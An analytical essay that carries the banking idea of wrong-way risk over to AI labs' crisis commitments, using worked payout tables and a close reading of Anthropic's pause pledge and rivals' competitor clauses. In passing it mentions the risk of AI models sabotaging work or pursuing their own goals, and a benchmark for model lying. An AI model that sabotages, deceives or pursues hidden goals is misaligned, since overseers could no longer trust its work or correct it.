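# Wrong-way risk in the commitments AI labs make for crises

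## What wrong-way risk means in finance

Wrong-way risk is a banking term for a contract in which the party that owes money becomes more likely to default as the amount it owes grows. For example, an insurer might sell cover against a fall in house prices and keep its own reserves in mortgages. When house prices fall, its customers' claims grow while its reserves lose value. Non-financial promises can have the same fault. Companies that build advanced AI have said, for example, that they will halt development if a model becomes too dangerous to handle. A company would have to act on that pledge when it has a powerful model and perhaps rivals close behind, which may also be when it is least willing to do so. For promises in general, wrong-way risk is the risk that a promisor is least likely to keep its word when the promise requires the most of it. Applying the term to AI companies is an analogy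 rather than established usage.

### Exposure, default and recovery

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and the two firms that sign one are each other's counterparties. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), a chapter of the international rulebook on bank capital, defines counterparty credit risk as the risk that the other party defaults before the final settlement of the transaction's cash flows. With a loan, only the lender faces this risk. A derivative can gain value for either party as markets move, so neither knows in advance which of them will be owed money, or how much.

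Three quantities determine the likely loss. Exposure is what a party would lose if its counterparty failed at a given moment and paid nothing. It equals the market value of the contract when that value is positive and zero otherwise, because a firm that owes money to a counterparty loses nothing when the counterparty goes bankrupt. The probability of default is the chance that the counterparty fails within a given period. The recovery rate is the share of the claim that creditors eventually get back, and one minus the recovery rate is the loss given default.

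Banks combine the three in the credit valuation adjustment (CVA), the amount by which the risk of default lowers the value of a contract. In the usual calculation, as the financial software firm FINCAD presents it, the bank divides the life of the contract into periods and adds up the expected losses:

CVA = (1 − R) × Σ qᵢ vᵢ

Here R is the recovery rate, qᵢ is the probability that the counterparty defaults in period i, and vᵢ is the present value of the expected exposure in that period. The simple form assumes that exposure and default are independent, so the counterparty is no more likely to default when it owes a large amount than when it owes nothing.

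Where that assumption fails, the average exposure is the wrong number to use. A creditor loses money only in the futures where the counterparty actually defaults, and what matters is the size of the claim in those futures. The general formula in Brigo and Vrins (2016), in *Disentangling wrong-way risk*, therefore takes expected exposure conditional on default:

CVA = (1 − R) × Σ qᵢ × E[discounted exposure in period i, given default in period i]

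If exposure and default are independent, the condition has no effect and the general formula reduces to the simple one. The contract carries wrong-way risk if dependence between them raises the CVA, and right-way risk if it lowers the CVA. Right-way risk means the promisor is best able to perform when it owes most.

Suppose a claim is worth 100 in 10% of cases and nothing otherwise, and the counterparty defaults in 5% of cases with no recovery. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, the claim has value in 100 and the counterparty defaults in 50. The expected loss depends on how many futures are in both groups.

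| Where the 50 defaults fall | Defaults while the claim is worth 100 | Expected loss | Chance of payment when the claim is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the claim's value | 5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Only where the claim is worth 100 | 50 | 5 | 50% |
| Only where the claim is worth nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, the claim has an average value of 10 and the counterparty has a 5% default rate. An analyst who knew only those two figures could not tell a loss of 0.5 from a loss of 5. In the second row, the counterparty pays only half the time when it owes anything. Its default rate is still only 5% because that rate also counts the futures in which it owes nothing.

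*CVA and Wrong-Way Risk* (Hull and White, 2012) models the dependence between exposure and default by tying the counterparty's hazard rate, which is its probability of default over the next instant, to a market variable or to the value of the dealer's portfolio with that counterparty. In a simple version, the hazard rate is h = exp(a + bx), where x is the portfolio's value and a is set to keep the overall default probability in line with market prices. A positive b means wrong-way risk, a negative b means right-way risk, and a b of zero means the hazard rate doesn't depend on the portfolio's value.

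Finding b is harder. Aziz, Boetcher and colleagues warn in *Best market practice for calculation and reporting of wrong-way risk* that historical data may not reveal the dependence, and that many of the large dependencies of the 2008 crisis had left no trace in earlier data. According to FINCAD, banks' own models attribute an increase in CVA of only 7 to 10% to wrong-way risk. That may be reasonable for a broad portfolio in ordinary times, but it is a poor guide to extreme cases. When the investment firm Archegos Capital Management defaulted in 2021, the losses were more than ten times the exposure that models had forecast, according to the Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026). The Committee says the forecasts were too low because the models neglected how concentrated and hard to sell the firm's positions were, and adds that wrong-way risk magnified the losses.

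### Specific, general and right-way risk

A firm that sells put options on its own shares creates wrong-way risk. A put gives its buyer the right to sell shares to the firm at a fixed price. If that price is 50 and the shares fall to 5, the firm owes the buyer 45 a share at a time when it is probably close to failure. Pugachevsky's *Wrong-way Risk* uses such puts to illustrate specific wrong-way risk, which arises from the nature of a single transaction or arrangement. Collateral, the assets set aside to pay the beneficiary if the promisor fails, can have the same defect. The Risk.net glossary entry *Wrong-way risk (WWR)* gives the example of a counterparty that posts its own bonds, which lose their value in the event they are supposed to cover.

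General wrong-way risk arises when something outside the contract, such as a recession, both raises exposures and weakens counterparties. In Pugachevsky's example, a bank enters a currency swap with a large emerging-market bank, receiving dollars and paying in the local currency. If the emerging-market bank fails, the local currency has very probably dropped too, so the dollars it owes are worth far more than the local currency due in return. A creditor may be able to avoid specific wrong-way risk by choosing another counterparty or changing the terms, but this helps less against general wrong-way risk because a currency crisis also hurts the other local banks.

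The standard example of right-way risk is a gold producer that agrees to sell gold to a dealer in the future at a fixed price. The producer is most likely to fail when the price of gold is low, but the contract then favours the producer, so the dealer loses little or nothing if the producer fails.

Whether a risk is right-way or wrong-way can change with circumstances. Aziz and colleagues describe an airline that uses a swap to protect itself against expensive oil. The airline owes money on the swap when oil is cheap, and cheap fuel is good for airlines, so the bank on the other side appears to have right-way risk. But in the 2008 crisis, oil was cheap because of a severe recession, which also reduced the number of passengers. The bank then had wrong-way risk, because the airline owed it money when the airline was less able to pay.

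### The bond insurers and AIG

Bond insurers, or "monolines", had a single line of business, which was promising to keep up the payments on a bond if its issuer defaulted. The European Central Bank's *"Monoline" financial guarantors* (2008) traces the first of them to the early 1970s, when they insured only the debts of American states and cities. By the end of 2006 the industry had insured securities with a face value of about $2.4 trillion. Customers were paying for the insurers' own credit ratings, often the top grade of AAA, and the insurers kept those ratings by covering only securities that seemed unlikely to default in large numbers at once.

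By then the insurers had also moved into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many debts and divides the pool into slices, with the junior slices absorbing losses first. The insurers covered the senior slices, many of which were backed by risky American mortgages. When the mortgage market declined in 2007, those slices lost value, which gave the banks that had insured them large claims but also ruined the insurers. ISDA's *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a study by the derivatives industry's trade association, notes that the insurers had generally used their high ratings to resist posting collateral. Some contracts did require it, but only after several downgrades, when the insurer would already be in trouble.

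ACA was the first bond insurer to fail, announcing in the autumn of 2007 that losses would wipe out its equity. The Canadian bank CIBC had hedged $3.5 billion of subprime assets with ACA and expected a charge of $2 billion, Risk.net reported in *Monolines in a world of pain*. Ambac had $29.2 billion of exposure to CDOs of this kind and MBIA $19.3 billion, yet according to Euromoney's *Structured finance market round up*, the rating agency Moody's saw a moderate chance of a capital shortfall at Ambac and thought one unlikely at MBIA. MBIA had net losses of $1.9 billion for 2007 and $2.7 billion for 2008, HousingWire reported.

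ISDA found from the accounts of twelve large banks that they wrote down their claims on the bond insurers by about $54 billion between 2007 and 2010, with four banks accounting for $43 billion of that. These are accounting charges, and at the end of 2010 the banks could still hope to recover part of them. Some settlements show more directly what the insurance was worth. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS cancelled policies with a market value of $6.6 billion in return for roughly $2 billion, or about 30 cents on the dollar.

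ISDA points out that the banks would have lost more without the insurance, because the insurers absorbed some of the losses before failing. MBIA reported paying $1.4 billion in claims on one class of home loans. A promise can also lose value without the promisor collapsing. The Basel Committee (2011) attributed about a third of the counterparty losses in the crisis to defaults and the other two-thirds to write-downs, as the market came to doubt that counterparties would pay.

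American International Group (AIG), a larger insurance company with about $1 trillion in assets, had made the same bet. By the end of 2007 it had sold $527 billion of credit default swaps, contracts under which the seller covers the loss if a bond defaults. In *AIG in Hindsight*, McDonald and Paulson (2015) report that swaps on CDOs of mixed assets, many of them mortgages, made up $78 billion of that total but produced 98% of the 2007 loss on all the swaps.

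AIG's AAA rating had allowed it to sell such swaps without posting collateral at the outset, according to *AIG Remains in TARP* by SIGTARP, the US government's bailout inspector. Many of the contracts tied later collateral payments to AIG's own rating. For instance, as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range, Goldman Sachs could demand collateral only once the insured assets had fallen by more than 4%. On 15 September 2008, all three main rating agencies cut AIG below that range. The downgrades were a sign that AIG was weakening, and they also increased what it owed. The collateral its counterparties demanded rose from $23.4 billion on 12 September to $32.0 billion, and the part AIG had failed to post rose from $4.5 billion to $12.4 billion.

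AIG could not draw on healthy reserves elsewhere, because it had made a second bet on property. Its life insurance companies had lent out their bonds for cash, and AIG had put much of that cash into mortgage securities. The bond-lending business lost about $21 billion in 2008, and on 15 September alone the borrowers took back $5.2 billion in cash. AIG as a whole lost $99.3 billion that year. The US government began a rescue on 16 September that eventually reached $182.3 billion, and AIG's counterparties were paid what they were owed because taxpayers backed the company.

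Without the rescue, those counterparties might have been able to bear their direct losses. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the banks would have kept the $22.4 billion of collateral they already held, and that the unpaid remainder would not have exceeded 10% of equity at any of the six most exposed banks. They also think this figure may understate the danger. If those six banks had sold assets to restore their balance sheets, they would have had to sell about $312 billion of them into a falling market.

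Aziz and colleagues class the bond insurers as a case of specific wrong-way risk, so severe that it could wipe out the value of the contract. That fits each policy on its own, since the insurer was covering losses that would bankrupt it. But the episode also involved general wrong-way risk, because the same fall in house prices hit AIG and the bond insurers together. A bank that had spread its insurance among several of them would have gained little extra protection.

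### Frontier AI labs and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. Many have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, called the underlying promise an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the company will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky's main example of X is the ability to coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

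Twelve companies had a safety framework by December 2025, when the research organisation METR last updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, most commonly for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. Most also specify when the company will test whether a model is near a threshold. The frameworks contain two main kinds of safeguard. Eleven include security measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model and remove its restrictions. All twelve include deployment measures, which limit what users can get the model to do.

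Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a model's release, and eight contain conditions for halting its development. These clauses are the most like an insurance policy. They cost the company little while its models stay below the thresholds, but could cost it a great deal if a model crosses one before the safeguards are ready. Companies wrote the frameworks voluntarily at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. All twelve frameworks allow the company to revise them over time.

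## How to test what a promise is worth in a crisis

A lender can state its loss from a default as a sum of money. Much of what a frontier lab promises is conduct, such as halting a training run or guarding a model's weights, and a lab can fall short of that without missing a payment. Two quantities still carry over from finance. They are what the promisor owes, in money or in action, and the performance rate, which is the share of what is due that the promisor actually delivers. Both can differ between trigger scenarios, the events in which the promise should take effect.

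### Cannot, will not, may not

A lab without enough money, staff or computing power to keep a promise cannot keep it, however willing it is. A shortage of insurance could put a lab in this position. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as potential lawsuits would require. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A lab without enough insurance would have to pay a large judgment out of its own assets, and the accident that led to the judgment might also reduce those assets.

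Other promisors could keep their word but will not, because they now have more to lose by doing so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes a 2018 OpenAI pledge that carries this risk. If a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would have to act on that pledge near the end of a race, when it would lose the most by dropping out.

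Sometimes a court, creditor or government prevents a promisor from keeping its promise, even if it wants to. OpenAI had told users that it would permanently remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected that the demand, made by the New York Times and other plaintiffs, conflicted with its privacy commitments, and appealed.

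How to prevent a broken promise depends on why it would be broken. Money set aside in advance helps if the lab would otherwise be unable to pay, and a penalty may persuade a lab that is unwilling. Neither would have helped OpenAI's users, since the company already had the means to delete their chats and wanted to do so. A severe accident could also cause several failures at once. For example, damages might use up a lab's cash while a government takes control of its models.

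### Measuring the shortfall

Let D be what is due in a trigger scenario and R the performance rate. The promisor then delivers D × R, and the average delivery across scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, is

E[DR] = E[D] E[R] + Cov(D, R)

The first term is what the beneficiary would receive on average if the performance rate were unrelated to the amount due. The covariance corrects for any link between them. It is negative if the performance rate tends to be below average when the amount due is above average. This is called wrong-way risk, and a positive covariance is called right-way risk.

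The averages should include only scenarios that trigger the promise. A lab owes nothing under an accident pledge in a year without an accident, so counting that year as a promise kept would overstate R.

In the following invented example, a lab pledges to pay for the harm from an accident, up to $10 billion.

| Accident | Probability | Harm | Amount due | Performance rate | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
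| Lab stays solvent | 60% | $5bn | $5bn | 100% | $5bn |
| Lab becomes insolvent | 30% | $50bn | $10bn | 10% | $1bn |
| State has taken over the lab | 10% | $100bn | $10bn | 0% | $0 |
| Weighted average | | $28bn | $7bn | 63% | $3.3bn |

On average, victims suffer $28 billion of harm and receive $3.3 billion, so $24.7 billion goes unpaid. Of that, $21 billion is harm above the cap, which the lab never promised to cover. A lab with a 63% performance rate in every accident would deliver $4.41 billion of the $7 billion it did promise, so average unreliability accounts for $2.59 billion of the shortfall. The remaining $1.11 billion is due to wrong-way risk, because the lab pays in full when it owes $5 billion but pays little or nothing when it owes $10 billion. If the lab had the same average rate but paid in full after the two worse accidents and only 38% after the mild one, victims would receive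 $5.15 billion.

Wrong-way risk is the smallest of the three parts here, but its size depends heavily on where the lab sets the cap. Suppose the lab removes the cap and promises to pay for all harm, but has no more money than before. It still pays $5 billion, $1 billion and nothing, so victims are no better off. The shortfall from the cap disappears, but the shortfall from wrong-way risk grows to about $13.7 billion.

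Suppose the lab instead lowers the cap to $5 billion. It then owes the same amount after every accident, so the covariance is zero, even though it still pays almost nothing after the two worst. A lab could therefore remove the measured wrong-way risk from a pledge by promising less. To catch this, an analyst should also compare payment with harm in each scenario. In the two worst accidents, the harm averages $62.5 billion and the lab pays $0.75 billion, or 1.2% of the harm.

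### What makes a commitment credible

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave it worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. But belief alone doesn't protect a beneficiary. Banks believed in the bond insurers' AAA ratings until 2007. A beneficiary needs a good reason to expect the actor to follow through in the trigger scenario itself.

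In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, North borrows the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between two reasons a commitment can be credible. A commitment has motivational credibility if the promisor will still want to honour it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if the promisor cannot do otherwise, as when Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

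Motivational credibility is exposed to wrong-way risk because a crisis can change what the promisor wants. North describes a ruler who promises to let subjects keep part of what they produce. The ruler benefits from keeping the promise as long as he values the future revenue from more productive subjects. A fiscal crisis, which historically tended to come from war, shortens the ruler's time horizon and makes it more tempting to confiscate the subjects' wealth at once. A long record of restraint in peacetime is therefore weak evidence about what the ruler will do in a war.

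The same problem affects a lab that relies on its reputation. Schelling (1956) observes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can stake their reputation on a bargain only if others will see whether they kept it, and that many agreements hold only because cheating would spoil future ones. A lab that expects either to win a decisive lead or to fail has fewer future agreements to protect.

A penalty can replace some of that lost motive, but it has to be large enough for the crisis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that halting development costs a lab $1 billion when its rivals are far behind and $10 billion when one of them is a week away. A $3 billion penalty for carrying on would outweigh the cost of halting in the first case but not in the second. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers and government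 agencies would file dated plans for specified emergencies. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act once their declared triggers were met. The aim is to curb "cheap talk", meaning commitments that cost nothing to announce and that the speaker is unlikely to honour.

Courts can also penalize a broken promise. Schelling calls the right to be sued "the power to make a promise", since few people would lend to or contract with a company they couldn't take to court. But that power is worth little if the company has nothing to lose, as in Schelling's example of a contractor with no assets to pay damages.

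Loopholes also weaken a commitment. Schelling argues that a threat is most believable when it leaves the person making it little room for judgment. By the same reasoning, a lab's commitment is less believable if the lab itself decides whether the commitment has been triggered. Labs can also change the terms. Anthropic describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and put three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy with each version, so outsiders can at least see whether a change has weakened the policy.

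Removing all discretion can also be dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses it to show that being hard to call off can make a threat both credible and dangerous. A lab that halted automatically because of a faulty test would do far less damage, but Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

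Some writers doubt that a lab can make a credible safety promise by itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that sincerely wants to cooperate needs outside enforcement, because its shareholders may push it to cut corners when competitors gain ground. But there is some evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a delay that no outsider has imposed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, until at least January 2027 to address safety and security concerns. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent measures as voluntary. However, a delay of some weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt, and choosing to wait is easier than keeping an old promise that has become more burdensome.

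*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that asking how trustworthy a developer is, apart from its explicit promises, may be more useful than asking how to make those promises credible. Everyone would like the benefits of making a promise without having to keep it, and outsiders often cannot judge whether a lab has done a complex technical task well. Relying on a developer's character seems sensible for duties that nobody can write down in advance, but a judgment of character formed in ordinary times has the same weakness as the ruler's peacetime record.

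### Guesses, prices and preparation

The probabilities in the $10 billion example are invented, and any estimates for a real lab would be guesses. Lawfare cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more.

Even banks, which have market prices to work from, struggle to estimate wrong-way risk from past data. In *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments*, Turlakov (2012) instead describes specific crises and estimates the exposure in each. In one example, including a government default that moves interest rates by five percentage points raises the credit valuation adjustment on a ten-year interest-rate swap from 0.078% to 0.127% a year. Turlakov assumes in this example that the counterparty's default is independent of the government's, so the whole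 increase comes from including the crisis in the calculation.

Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues for a similar exercise on the most severe AI risks. Using shared scenarios wouldn't make the probabilities accurate, but it would let outsiders compare different labs' promises.

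An analyst can often find the direction of wrong-way risk by ranking the scenarios, without knowing how likely each one is. In the example, changing the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 80%, 15% and 5% lowers the loss from wrong-way risk from $1.11 billion to $0.74 billion. But the covariance stays negative for any probabilities that leave some chance of both mild and severe accidents, because the lab performs worse in every scenario where it owes more.

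Promises about conduct are harder to value than promises of money because conduct has no obvious price. If a lab promises to halt for six months and resumes after three, its performance rate might seem to be 50%, but it could be close to zero if the lab then does the dangerous training that the halt was meant to prevent. Schelling notes that when people cannot observe performance, they have to base the bargain on something they can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman by sales rather than effort. A lab's promise might similarly refer to computing power used or tests completed, though the lab could meet such a target without achieving the promise's purpose.

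Even past conduct can be hard to score. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) rated companies on public evidence that they had followed their 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The commitments were often vague and nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies, so a low score may partly reflect a failure to publish evidence. The scores are also closer to an average for ordinary conditions than to a forecast for a crisis, when a company that scored 83% could still break the one commitment that had become hard to keep.

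The formula also leaves out anything a promise achieves before a crisis. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing AI development unnecessarily. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the labs' commitments, argues that announcing a good action makes a lab more likely to take it and can lead other labs to copy it. It adds that labs should keep their plans distinct from binding commitments. Plans can also help labs coordinate, because labs that know how their rivals would respond to a given danger have less reason to assume the worst. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players preferred to cooperate but stopped investing in a shared defence when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay.

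Meeting a dated goal before a crisis can reduce what a lab has to do later, since a lab whose safeguards are ready before its model crosses a threshold may not have to halt at all. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. However, Anthropic judged the result itself and faced no emergency at the time.

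## Pause and safeguard pledges under race pressure

Anthropic's pledge to halt development if its safeguards fell behind is an obvious test case for wrong-way risk. The company made it in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026.

### How Anthropic's pledge changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each matched to what a model could do. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, regardless of what rivals did. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

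Anthropic met one of these duties early. In May 2025 it applied the third level of safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. But eight days earlier, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal anything. That may well be right, but a company is unlikely to miss a standard if it can narrow that standard shortly before having to meet it.

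The timing of the 2026 rewrite raises a similar doubt. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to argue that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The sequence fits wrong-way risk, since the promise changed as the time to keep it approached, but it doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

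In Version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its new public roadmap contains dated goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments".

Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026.

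### The three scenarios in Appendix A

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains what remains of the pause pledge. It is a competitor clause, a passage that makes a lab's duties depend on what rival labs do. Two of its three scenarios involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The last row of the table below is not in the appendix and covers the case that the three scenarios leave out.

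| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead: Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Careful rivals: strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
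| A better safeguard elsewhere: strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or beat it | Not necessarily |
| A close race with a careless rival | Nothing specific to this situation | No |

Pausing can end the duty in the first row, because a lab's lead shrinks while it pauses. Suppose the missing safeguards would take six months to build. With an eight-month lead, Anthropic could finish them before anyone caught up, but with a two-month lead, the duty could lapse with four months of work left. The second row might then apply if the rival that caught up was careful, but if the rival was careless, Anthropic would have no further duty to delay.

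The second row applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor, so one careless competitor is enough to rule it out. If there were five competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five could do so would be about 33%. Anthropic would also need to know that they could, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

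Some of Anthropic's duties still apply in a close race with a careless rival, though none obliges it to stop. It must keep publishing reports on the risks of its models. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. It also plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

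The 2023 pledge committed Anthropic to a great deal in a close race with a careless rival, when it might well have failed to deliver. Version 3.4 does not require a delay in that case, so Anthropic can carry on without breaking its word. As with the lab in the earlier example that lowers the cap on its compensation, the change reduces the measured wrong-way risk without making the public any better protected.

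The change still has a benefit. A government that reads the new policy knows it can't count on Anthropic to stop, as it might have if it believed the old pledge, and can prepare accordingly.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development. The lab that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. When the policy changed, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models.

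The strength of the argument that a pause would make the world less safe depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's carry 5%, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%. If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on as before, the risk falls to 5%. For the pause to increase the risk, Anthropic's absence would have to push the rival's own risk above 6.9%, for instance because the rival no longer had safety research to copy or a careful competitor to keep up with. So a lab that makes this argument has to believe that its presence at the frontier removes more risk than its models add, not just that the rival would continue.

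Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a lab's good practices spread to rivals because they attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that job candidates tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become much more interested in it. He thinks the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, which is a reason not to fall behind. But if rivals copy responsible practices, some might also copy a pause, in which case a pause by one lab would do more good than the collective-action argument implies.

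Every lab can justify continuing on the grounds that others will, so two labs could both carry on even if each would prefer that both stop. Anthropic accepts this and says the best solution is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. In a June 2026 paper on slowing AI development, Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. Wealth Professional reported in *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* that the company would be prepared to slow or pause if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions.

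Critics, including Fortune (2026), were quick to note that Anthropic was advocating the option of a pause soon after scrapping a promise to do something similar. The title of a Tech Trenches blog post, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, is close to a definition of wrong-way risk. The post accepts that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the June paper, is sincere, but argues that his concern "keeps hitting the same competitive wall", which has become harder to overcome. It points out that the paper appeared three days after Anthropic filed to go public.

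Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy, which states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the three scenarios don't cover. This signals its intent and gives employees something to cite in an argument with management, but it commits Anthropic to almost nothing. Any company is free to pause, and Anthropic would keep its word even if it thought hard about pausing and decided against it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had seriously considered pausing.

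### Competitor clauses at other labs

Anthropic takes on a duty when its rivals are careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead allowed OpenAI to lower the safeguards it required if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

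These conditions are worth having, especially public acknowledgement, which would prevent a silent retreat, but two of the four get easier to meet as the situation gets worse. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, anyone who wants to misuse AI can already do so, so one more dangerous model adds less to the total risk. Staying more protective than the rival is also easy if the rival has almost no protection. If several labs adopted the same rule, the least protective lab would set the minimum for the rest. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

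Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did the same. In its framework of the same month, Meta promised more firmly to stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk if it could not reduce the danger. However, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model with the same capability, Meta's own would arguably not be unique, so the promise depended on competitors even though it did not mention them.

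Under the framework it published in August 2025, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark for lying. This fixed threshold would not loosen if a competitor became careless, but it was very lenient, and xAI could change it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2026 that labs had weakened their commitments.

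OpenAI's 2018 Charter went much further than any of these clauses. It pledged that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter is appealing because, if two careful labs are racing, one can remove the pressure on both by joining the other. But OpenAI has several ways to avoid acting on it, since it would first have to accept that a direct competitor shares its values, is ahead, and is close to success. The promise also doesn't apply if the leading project is careless. Anthropic's appendix has the same gap, though the companies wrote the two documents eight years apart and for different purposes.

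### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The trigger in one of these policies was met in November 2026. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be crossed in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the usual rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. Double the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply them by 81.

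On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. The first filing, on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had occurred in the past. Anthropic based the November determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain.

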